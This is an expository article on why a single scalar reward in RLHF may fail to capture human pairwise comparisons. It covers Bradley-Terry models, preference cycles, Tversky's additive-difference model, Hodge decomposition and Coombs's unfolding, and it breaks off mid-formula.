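# When a single scalar reward cannot summarize human comparisons

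## How comparisons become a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. These judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score any response, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Each score is a scalar, a single number, even though the rater may have weighed accuracy, brevity, tone and other qualities before choosing.

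Giving each response a single score can reproduce only some patterns of choice. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit this cycle. Single scores also fail if the appeal of A depends on which response it is compared with. Psychologists and statisticians have modelled comparisons since the 1920s, and some of their models don't use a single scale. In an ideal-point model, for instance, each rater has a favourite mix of features and likes a response less the further it is from that mix. Whether reward models need more than a single scale depends on how people choose.

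### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI pipeline that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The reward model was a smaller GPT-3 with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model responded to new prompts, the reward model scored each response, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

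Raters in this project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters it was trained on and about 70% of those made by other raters. The remaining quarter or so could reflect carelessness, honest disagreement, or some pattern that no single score can represent, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

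Developers have since collected comparisons in different ways. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows interfaces that use a thumbs-up button, allow ties, or rate how much better one response is on an eight-point scale, but adds that almost everyone still trains on pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the best known of these, direct preference optimization, still assumes the same link between scores and choices.

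### The Bradley-Terry model

That link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability of choosing A over B. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to one. Equivalently, A's score minus B's is the log odds of choosing A, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

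Suppose A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. A leads B by 1, so raters choose A over B with probability σ(1), about 0.73. B also leads C by 1, so they choose B over C with the same probability. A leads C by 2, so they choose A over C with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change these probabilities because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of the same course, only differences between scores matter.

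Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A over B and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Each comparison pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice: 0.27 after the expected pick, 0.73 after the surprising one. This is logistic regression on differences in score, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

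Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the logistic curve from a set of assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every response has a true value for its prompt, and that each rater perceives this value with a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better. They also assume that the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution across raters. A Gaussian distribution gives the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 instead. The curve that turns score differences into probabilities is called the link function, and the choice between these two makes little difference. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 each, the logistic link implies that A beats C with probability 0.88, and the Gaussian link implies 0.89. Neither can produce a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats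 C and C usually beats A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a decisive disadvantage of the link-function approach, since human preferences may contain such cycles.

Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are usually sparse. Raters compare each response in a typical RLHF dataset only once, whereas each player in a chess league meets many others. The reward model therefore has to infer scores from the text, using what it has learned from other prompts. Such a dataset also cannot show a cycle directly, because a cycle requires at least three responses compared with one another.

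### What one score per response assumes

The first assumption is transitivity, which has a weaker and a stronger form when choices are probabilistic. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, and also requires the log odds of A beating C to equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 each, a probability of 0.80 for A beating C would satisfy strong transitivity but contradict Bradley-Terry, which requires 0.88.

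Giving each response a single score also assumes that the score doesn't depend on the comparison context. This context is everything besides the prompt and the response that might affect the rater's choice, especially the other response on the screen. The reward model computes r(x, A) without using B, but a rater's judgment of A may depend on B. For example, a rater can miss a wrong date in A until they see the correct one in B.

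This is different from dependence on the prompt, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because many papers call the prompt the "context." A scalar reward model takes the prompt x as input along with the response, so it can score a one-line answer high when the user asked for one line and low when the user asked for an essay. Its scores for different prompts need not be related. The restriction applies only to responses to the same prompt.

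Economists call a related assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows how it can fail, using three one-word messages: dog, cat and feline. Suppose half of people prefer "dog" and the other half prefer "cat" or "feline", with no preference between those two. Every two-way comparison comes out even, so Bradley-Terry fits them all exactly with equal scores. In a choice among all three, those scores give "dog" a one-third chance of being chosen, although half of people would still choose it. The error appears only when someone uses the scores to predict a choice from a larger set.

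### Within-rater cycles, between-rater cycles and comparison context

Objections to scalar rewards often run three different failures together.

A within-rater cycle occurs when one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi say such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. A single circular triple proves little, because someone who follows Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and independent choices, will produce one about 13% of the time by chance. In a real within-rater cycle, the person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A each more than half the time over repeated choices, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

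A between-rater cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues assume that every individual is transitive, and prove that, setting ties aside, scores can match the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. For three responses, they found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways of dividing raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, but this theorem assumes that each rater's ranking is drawn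 at random from a particular probability model. Real raters may agree far more than the model assumes, so the theorem is little guide to how often cycles occur in practice.

Dependence on the comparison context can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Xing then constructs a case in which A is best on careful reflection, B second and C last, but raters easily spot the difference between B and C and barely spot the difference between A and C. With one choice of parameters, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majority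 prefers the better option in every pair, but the loop sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can reproduce the probabilities exactly, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A.

The reason is that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average chance of beating the responses it was compared with, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. In Xing's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64% because it easily beats C, so B gets the higher score despite losing to A. If raters had compared A and B three times as often as either other pair, A would have scored highest. Munos and colleagues also prove that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot fit the preferences exactly, the fitted scores change with the mix of responses sampled. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan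 and Ravikumar (2026) describe the result of training in such cases as the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, in which frequent pairs count for more.

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Exact scores exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| Log odds that do not add up | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | yes | yes | no |
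| Example from Xing | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | yes | no | no |
| Condorcet paradox | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | no |

If a rater's preferences consistently form a cycle, the rater's view of a response must depend on what it is compared with, because fixed personal scores cannot produce a cycle. Xing's example shows that this dependence can also occur without a cycle. Giving each rater, or each group of like-minded raters, a separate set of scores would remove a cycle that arises between raters, but not one within a single rater's preferences. Capturing the dependence requires a model that takes the other response into account.

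### Why training uses a scalar anyway

The appeal of Bradley-Terry is largely practical, and using it doesn't require believing that human values lie on a single scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complex process, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several candidates. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling then trains the language model on the selected responses. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Scoring 30 candidates takes 30 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take 435. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes this quadratic growth as prohibitive for models that judge responses two at a time. It also observes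 that reward systems with separate scores for several criteria are still transitive, because they add the scores into one number before deciding.

Reinforcement learning needs something to maximize. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces its methods to control problems and games, where a fixed function supplies the reward. A learned score can replace that function, which a list of pairwise preferences cannot do. If the preferences are cyclic, there may be no response that beats all the others, so "best" needs a new definition before training can begin.

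A scalar reward can give the wrong probabilities and still be useful for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that later optimization needs only the right order of responses. That is true for picking the best candidate, but less so for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, where the size of a gap in scores determines how much drift is worth accepting. In both cases a reversed order does harm, while a predicted probability of 0.88 where raters would give 0.80 may do very little. A score that takes little compute and orders nearly every pair correctly may well be worth keeping. Any case for replacing it needs evidence from real comparisons about which of these failures occurs, how large it is, and which model repairs it.

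## How weighing several criteria can produce cycles

A rater with several criteria can make choices that form a cycle if they first compare the responses on each criterion and then combine the results. Cycles can't arise if the rater instead forms an overall judgement of each response before comparing them.

The simplest way to combine criteria before comparing responses is a fixed weighted sum, in which accuracy might count three times as much as brevity. Each response then has one total, which rules out cycles. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that this doesn't depend on adding. Any rule that scores each response separately and then compares the scores is transitive, including rules that multiply criteria or stop giving credit for brevity below some length. Having many criteria therefore doesn't rule out a scalar reward.

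### Winning on most criteria

Now suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on more criteria. Three responses have these ratings, where higher is better:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A rater who picks the response that wins on more criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no rating changes. This is the Condorcet paradox within a single rater, with criteria in place of voters. An equally weighted sum gives each response 6, which is a three-way tie.

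The rule ignores the size of each difference, so B's two-point lead over A on brevity counts for no more than A's one-point lead on accuracy. This is sensible for a rater who can tell which response is clearer but not by how much. Requiring a larger majority of criteria doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, note that choosing the option that ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve criteria can still produce a cycle once there are twelve options.

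The idea goes back to May (1954), who argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that people who judge by numerous criteria will have circular preferences. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with rankings arranged as in the table above. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 students chose in a cycle, all in the direction that the majority rule predicts. If the cycles came from random slips, both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of all 17 running the same way would be about 1 in 65,000. But the other 45 students had no cycle, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence.

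Measurements of language models can show the same pattern. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, response time and answer length as three votes on which model is better. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. But the benchmark's 23 models form 1,771 possible groups of three, so this figure does not estimate how often three randomly chosen models would form a cycle.

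Gordienko and colleagues also test a condition that rules such cycles out. The condition holds if the models can be placed along a line so that, on each criterion, they rank lower the further they are from the best model in either direction. For three items, this means the middle one never comes last. A, B and C above cannot be arranged this way because each comes last on some criterion. In the benchmark, the condition held across all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria.

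### Ignoring small differences

A cycle can also arise from only two criteria. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate response if the accuracy scores differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the shorter one. Let A, B and C have accuracy scores of 3, 2 and 1 and lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words. The rater picks B over A and C over B, because the scores in each pair are only one point apart and the second response is shorter. But the rater picks A over C, because A scores two points higher.

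Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the criteria are taken in order of importance, as letters are in a dictionary, and "semiorder" refers to the threshold below which a difference doesn't count. The cycle occurs only because of this threshold. A counts as equal to B in accuracy, and B as equal to C, but A is clearly more accurate than C.

The rule makes sense when the main criterion is hard to measure. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so treats candidates within three IQ points as equal and hires the more experienced one. Sorting the scores into fixed bands first would avoid cycles, because each candidate's band would be set before any comparison. But the boundaries between bands would be arbitrary, so a one-point difference would matter for some pairs of candidates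 and not for others.

Small differences can also add up over a series of choices. Tversky describes someone buying a basic car for $2,089 who agrees to add power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and realizes that the basic one was better value. Similarly, a rater could prefer a response each time one more useful caveat is added, yet prefer the original to the version with ten.

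Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe another way a cycle can arise. They draw on an experiment in which Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people gave more weight to a criterion when both options had a score on it. Suppose one student has an A in English and a B in maths, a second has a B in English and an A in history, and a third has an A in maths and a B in history. Anyone who relies mainly on the shared subject will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Responses to an open-ended prompt often differ in this way, with one giving a worked example that the other lacks, so the criteria that apply to both responses may change from pair to pair.

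### Tversky's additive-difference model

These rules are extreme cases of a model in which the rater uses all the information. Let uᵢ(A) be the value of response A to the rater on criterion i. In the additive-difference model, the rater takes the gap between the two responses on each criterion, applies a difference function φᵢ that converts the gap into an amount of influence, and adds up the results. The rater prefers A to B if

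φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) > 0.

Each difference function rises continuously with the gap, and reversing the gap reverses the function's sign. If every function is linear, the model reduces to a weighted sum. Choosing the option that wins on most criteria is the limiting case in which every gap has the same influence, whatever its size. Under the threshold rule, small gaps in accuracy have no influence.

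Less extreme functions can also produce cycles. In the ratings above, A leads B by one point each on accuracy and clarity and trails by two on brevity. The gaps between B and C, and between C and A, are the same three numbers in a different order, so all three comparisons have the same result. If A beats B, then B beats C and C beats A.

| How influence grows with the gap | A's total against B | Outcome |
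|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gap | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | three-way tie |
| As its square root | 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| As its square | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | B over A, C over B, A over C |

The direction of the cycle depends on whether the second point of difference matters more or less than the first.

Tversky proved the exact conditions under which the model is transitive. With one criterion, it always is. With two, it is transitive if and only if the two difference functions are identical up to a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t. An advantage on the first criterion then outweighs a disadvantage on the second exactly when t times the first gap exceeds the second gap, as in a weighted sum. The threshold rule fails this condition because accuracy has a threshold and length has none. With three or more criteria, the model is transitive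 if and only if every difference function is linear.

That condition is hard to meet because people's sensitivity to a difference rarely grows in exact proportion to its size. But the theorem covers every possible combination of ratings. If one function is not linear, a cycle must exist somewhere, though perhaps not among the responses people actually compare. If each of A's ratings is raised by one point and the square-root function stays the same, the cycle disappears, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. Such cycles are most likely among responses of similar overall quality.

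The way responses are presented may affect which method raters use. Tversky expected people to form overall judgements when they see the options one at a time, and to compare criterion by criterion when the display lines the options up by criterion. He also thought that comparing by criterion is often easier, because the rater can cancel out roughly equal differences and only has to compare like with like. Showing two responses side by side, as RLHF interfaces do, makes such comparisons easier. Tversky's own experiments produced cycles in some people, though Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence of cycles is still lacking.

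### An exact test on the log odds

Tversky extended the model to probabilities by passing the total through an increasing function. If that function is the logistic curve, the total is the log odds. The square-root rater then picks A over B with log odds of 0.59, or about 64% of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The log odds around the loop sum to 1.76. As noted earlier, exact scores exist if and only if every loop sums to zero, so no scores fit this rater exactly.

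Xing gives the full proof. If scores exist, the log odds around a loop sum to (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is zero. Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. We can set C's score to zero and every other response's score to the sum of the log odds along some path of comparisons leading to C. The choice of path doesn't matter, because if two paths had different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. The scores are therefore well defined.

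*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition with exchange rates. If changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars always returns the original amount, every currency can have a single price. If the round trip makes a profit, no set of prices is consistent with the rates. Taking logarithms turns the product of the exchange rates into a sum.

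The test can fail even when the choices contain no cycle. If A gains a point on every criterion, the square-root rater's choices no longer form a cycle. The log odds are then 1.83 for A over B, 0.59 for B over C and 1.73 for A over C. They sum to 0.68 around the loop instead of zero, so no set of scores matches them exactly.

When the data include every pair, checking every triangle is enough to find any inconsistency. When some pairs are missing, longer loops need checking too. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not. In a connected set of comparisons, the number of independent loops is the number of pairs compared, minus the number of responses, plus one, so four responses compared in all six pairs have three independent loops. Asking a rater to rank several responses, as OpenAI did, hides any cycles in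 that rater's preferences, because a single ranking cannot contain a cycle.

A nonzero sum can also arise just because the logistic curve is slightly wrong. If raters followed Thurstone's model, which uses a Gaussian curve, and chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the log odds would sum to about −0.10 around the loop even though every response had a true score. A small sum is therefore weak evidence that judgments depend on the comparison context. A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence because changing the curve cannot remove it.

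### Splitting the log odds into scores and cycles

Log odds estimated from real choices will never sum to exactly zero, so it helps to measure how far they are from doing so. Jiang and colleagues do this with the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, a result adapted from geometry. It writes the log odds of choosing A over B as

s(A) − s(B) + c(A, B),

where s is a score for each response and c is the cyclic component, the part that no scores can reproduce. The scores are those that come closest to the observed log odds by least squares, with pairs counted in proportion to how often raters compared them. This is an ordinary linear regression, and the cyclic component is what it leaves over.

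When every pair has been compared equally often, there is a simple formula. The score of each response is its average log odds against all the responses, counting zero for the comparison with itself. Take Xing's example from the previous section in its general form, with log odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. A's score is (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3, B's is (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3, and C's is (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε. The log odds then split as follows:

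| Choice | Log odds | From the scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −2ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| B over C | 5ε | 10ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| C over A | −ε | −8ε/3 | 5ε/3 |

The cyclic component is the same size, 5ε/3, on each step of the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Each response gains this amount against one opponent and loses it against the other, so the component cancels out of every response's average and cannot show up in scores built on those averages. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that the split between the cyclic component and the rest is unique when the model covers every pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds a reward model on the same kind of split.

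The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The cyclic part's share of the squared log odds is therefore a natural measure of how badly scores fail. That share is 31% in this example. It is 100% for the square-root rater with a full cycle, where every score is zero. Xing measured 4.2% in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, so this example is extreme.

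Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It also matters which items the cycles involve. People might have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A ranking is then reliable only between the groups. If the same pattern held for responses, a scalar reward would separate good ones from bad ones well and fail mainly when choosing among the best few.

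### What a Bradley-Terry fit returns

A developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not the loops sum to zero. Xing proves that when all the choices are close to even, the fitted scores are approximately the scores from the Hodge split. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 2ε to all three leaves the model unchanged and gives A a score of 8ε/3, B a score of 10ε/3 and C a score of zero. The model ranks B above A, although A wins both its comparisons.

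The approximation gets worse as the choices become more lopsided. The reason, which Okahara and colleagues spell out, is that a Bradley-Terry model fits probabilities, and the curve between scores and probabilities bends. A balanced set of comparisons therefore no longer guarantees that the fit recovers the scalar part exactly. With ε = 0.4, the formula gives 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, while the exact fit gives 0.98 and 1.11. The order is still wrong:

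| Choice | Actual probability | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A developer might not notice that the fitted model misses the cycle. Its average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.57 for a model with all three correct probabilities, but in practice the developer doesn't know the second number. For nearly even choices, Xing shows that the extra loss is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component, so a component half as large adds only a quarter as much loss.

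The reversal requires a large imbalance. In the approximation, B overtakes A only when the log odds of B over C exceed 3ε. With ε = 0.4, A beats B and C each 60% of the time, and B must beat C about 80% of the time to overtake A in an exact fit. Smaller inconsistencies distort the gaps between scores but don't change the order.

### Attention that varies between pairs

Xing explains such imbalances by what raters notice. In this model, each response has a deliberative reward R*, the value the rater would give it after considering everything relevant. The log odds of choosing A over B are

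η + β(R*(A) − R*(B)).

The attention multiplier β is zero or more and determines how much of the true difference affects the choice. The default η covers everything else that influences the choice, such as a habit of picking the first or better formatted response. Both can differ from pair to pair.

The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of acquiring it. The harder the evidence is to process, the smaller β becomes. Xing uses the theory as motivation but doesn't derive the whole model from it. *An Example of a Choice Cycle due to Costly Information Processing* (1990) had already shown that the effort of processing information can lead an otherwise ideal decision maker to choose in a cycle.

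In the example, the deliberative rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The multiplier is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. Something like this could happen if C contains a wrong date that B gives correctly and A doesn't mention. A and C have the largest gap in reward, yet raters choose between them almost at random. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, while Bradley-Terry treats both as a small gap in reward.

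If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, β only rescales the rewards and scores fit exactly. If β varies, scores generally do not fit, but the majority still favours the better response in every pair where β is above zero. Uneven attention alone therefore produces a cyclic component but never a cycle of majorities. A cycle of majorities requires something more, such as defaults that differ between pairs or one of the criterion-by-criterion rules above. Pooling different raters can also produce one, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) constructs pooled choices of this kind that no Bradley-Terry model fits.

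Log odds can pass the test even when raters' choices are biased. Suppose raters give every confident-sounding response the same bonus, regardless of what it is compared with. The bonus cancels around every loop, so exact scores still exist, but they reward a confident tone as well as quality. The test detects only biases that fail to cancel around at least one loop.

### Why choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and habit

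Each pair gives one number, its log odds, while the model has three unknowns: the difference in reward, the attention multiplier and the default. Xing proves that any rewards can fit the data. Whatever the rewards and multipliers are, the model fits if each default equals the observed log odds minus β(R*(A) − R*(B)).

With ε = 0.4, the log odds in the example are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these log odds with uneven attention and no defaults. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which make C the best response, fit them just as well if β is 1 throughout and the defaults are 1.4, 2.4 and 3.0, in the same order. The second explanation may seem far-fetched, but no number of further choices between these responses would be evidence against it, so any reason to reject it has to come from other information.

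Assuming no defaults would settle the order, because the majority in each pair would then be right. Counting how many opponents each response beats would put A first, whereas Bradley-Terry puts B first. The sizes of the gaps between rewards would remain unknown, because rewards of 10, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 if the pairs involving A received less attention.

Low attention also makes choices less informative. Even if the defaults are known to be zero, halving β roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to tell which of two responses is better. Xing's lower bound implies that if raters pick the better response 52.5% of the time, identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 choices.

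This limits what a more flexible reward model could achieve. A model that predicts every pair separately could reproduce all three probabilities in the example and would correctly put A ahead of B. It would still give A only a narrow lead over C, because that is how raters chose. If the cyclic component came from habits, the model would learn those habits. But a cycle isn't always a mistake. Tversky thought that rules like the threshold rule could be good approximations to what people want, because weighing everything at once is so hard. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the case for transitivity is strong but can sometimes be outweighed.

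Response times might help distinguish these explanations. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried almost none. But the experiment varied the size of the differences without hiding any. A rater who overlooks a wrong date may choose quickly, so response times might not reveal the hidden differences that matter most for reward models.

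## How unfolding recovers ideal points from preferences

Most people want an answer of moderate length, and they differ over what that length is, though the examples so far have treated shorter answers as always better. Ideal-point models represent such preferences by placing each rater's favourite mix of features, the ideal point, in the same space as the responses. Unfolding infers the positions of both the ideal points and the responses from the raters' preferences, so nobody has to measure the features first.

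### Folding a line at the ideal point

The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced unfolding in 1950 and developed it in his book *A Theory of Data* (1964). In *ABCD Animation*, Gonzalez describes one of Coombs's early examples, a row of coffee cups containing zero to four teaspoons of sugar. Someone who likes two teaspoons ranks that cup first, then the cups on either side, then the two at the ends.

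Folding the row at this person's ideal point, with the left half over the right, puts the cups in order of their distance from that point. This order is the person's ranking. Coombs called the full line the joint scale and each folded ranking an individual scale, as Busing (2010) recounts in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*. The researcher sees only the rankings, each folded at a different point, and has to find one line that could have produced them all.

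Suppose four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, are 50, 100, 200 and 400 words long. A rater prefers A to B if their ideal length is below 75 words, the midpoint between the two, and prefers B to A if it is above. Every pair has such a midpoint, and the rater's ranking changes only when the ideal length passes one. The six midpoints divide the line into seven intervals:

| Ideal length in words | Ranking, best first |
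|---|---|
| under 75 | A B C D |
| 75 to 125 | B A C D |
| 125 to 150 | B C A D |
| 150 to 225 | C B A D |
| 225 to 250 | C B D A |
| 250 to 300 | C D B A |
| over 300 | D C B A |

The other 17 of the 24 rankings cannot occur. For instance, no rater can put B or C last. More generally, no rater can rank the middle one of any three items last, as Tversky (1992) explains in the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the number of permitted rankings of m items as 1 + m(m − 1)/2. For ten items, that is 46 out of more than 3.6 million rankings.

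This restriction makes the model testable. If ten raters ranked four responses at random, the chance that some line would fit all ten rankings is less than 1 in 9,000, even though the researcher can choose the order and spacing of the responses after seeing the rankings. But the test is only demanding when raters disagree, because ten identical rankings always fit.

Rankings also carry some information about distances. C B A D appears in the table because the midpoint between A and D lies above the midpoint between B and C, which happens exactly when the gap from C to D is larger than the gap from A to B. If the gap from A to B were larger, B C D A would appear instead. A researcher can therefore learn which gap matters more to the raters without counting any words. If the raters judge length by proportion, so that going from 50 to 100 words feels like as big a step as going from 200 to 400,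 the two midpoints coincide and neither ranking occurs, leaving six. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021) prove in *Permutations of point sets in R^d* that four items can never produce fewer than six rankings.

### More than one dimension

Bennett and Hays extended unfolding to several dimensions in 1960, using preferences among hobbies as their example. Each hobby has a position on several attributes, each person has a favourite amount of each attribute, and people rank hobbies by their distance from that ideal combination. If people were comparing responses instead, the dimensions might be length and warmth.

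In a plane, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining two responses takes the place of the midpoint, and raters prefer the response on their side of it. With four responses, the six bisectors divide the plane into at most 18 regions, each with its own ranking, so at least six of the 24 possible rankings never occur. When there are 18 regions and D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, the missing six are the rankings that put D last, because wherever a rater's ideal point is, at least one corner of the triangle is further away than D.

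Carbonero and colleagues set out the general formula, a sum of Stirling numbers, which count permutations by their cycles. It gives these maximum numbers of permitted rankings:

| Items | All rankings | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 101 | 326 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 37 | 583 | 5,119 |

A three-dimensional unfolding model can fit every ranking of four items, so no ranking data could contradict it. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) explains why m − 1 dimensions always suffice for m items. If the items are placed at equal distances from one another, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron, every ranking matches the order of distances from some point inside. A test of unfolding therefore needs many more items than dimensions.

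Real rankings usually have no exact fit in two dimensions. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that at least 91.5% of the sets of rankings in PrefLib, an online library of preference data, have no such fit. Three raters and eight items can be enough to rule one out. In one pattern that Dvořák and colleagues search for, all three raters rank the same item fifth, and each of the seven other items is ranked above it by a different combination of raters. Fitting this pattern would require straight lines that split four points, the three raters and the fifth-placed item, into two groups in every possible way, and no four points in a plane allow that.

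An exact fit requires every rater to prefer the option closer to their ideal point in every pair, so a single mistaken comparison can rule it out. Distance may still approximate the preferences well when no exact fit exists, but a researcher needs a model that allows for error to judge whether it does.

### Distances and choice probabilities

The usual way to allow for error is to let the probability of a choice depend on the distances. Let a be a rater's ideal point and d(A, a) the distance from response A to it. Then

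P(A over B) = h(d²(B, a) − d²(A, a)),

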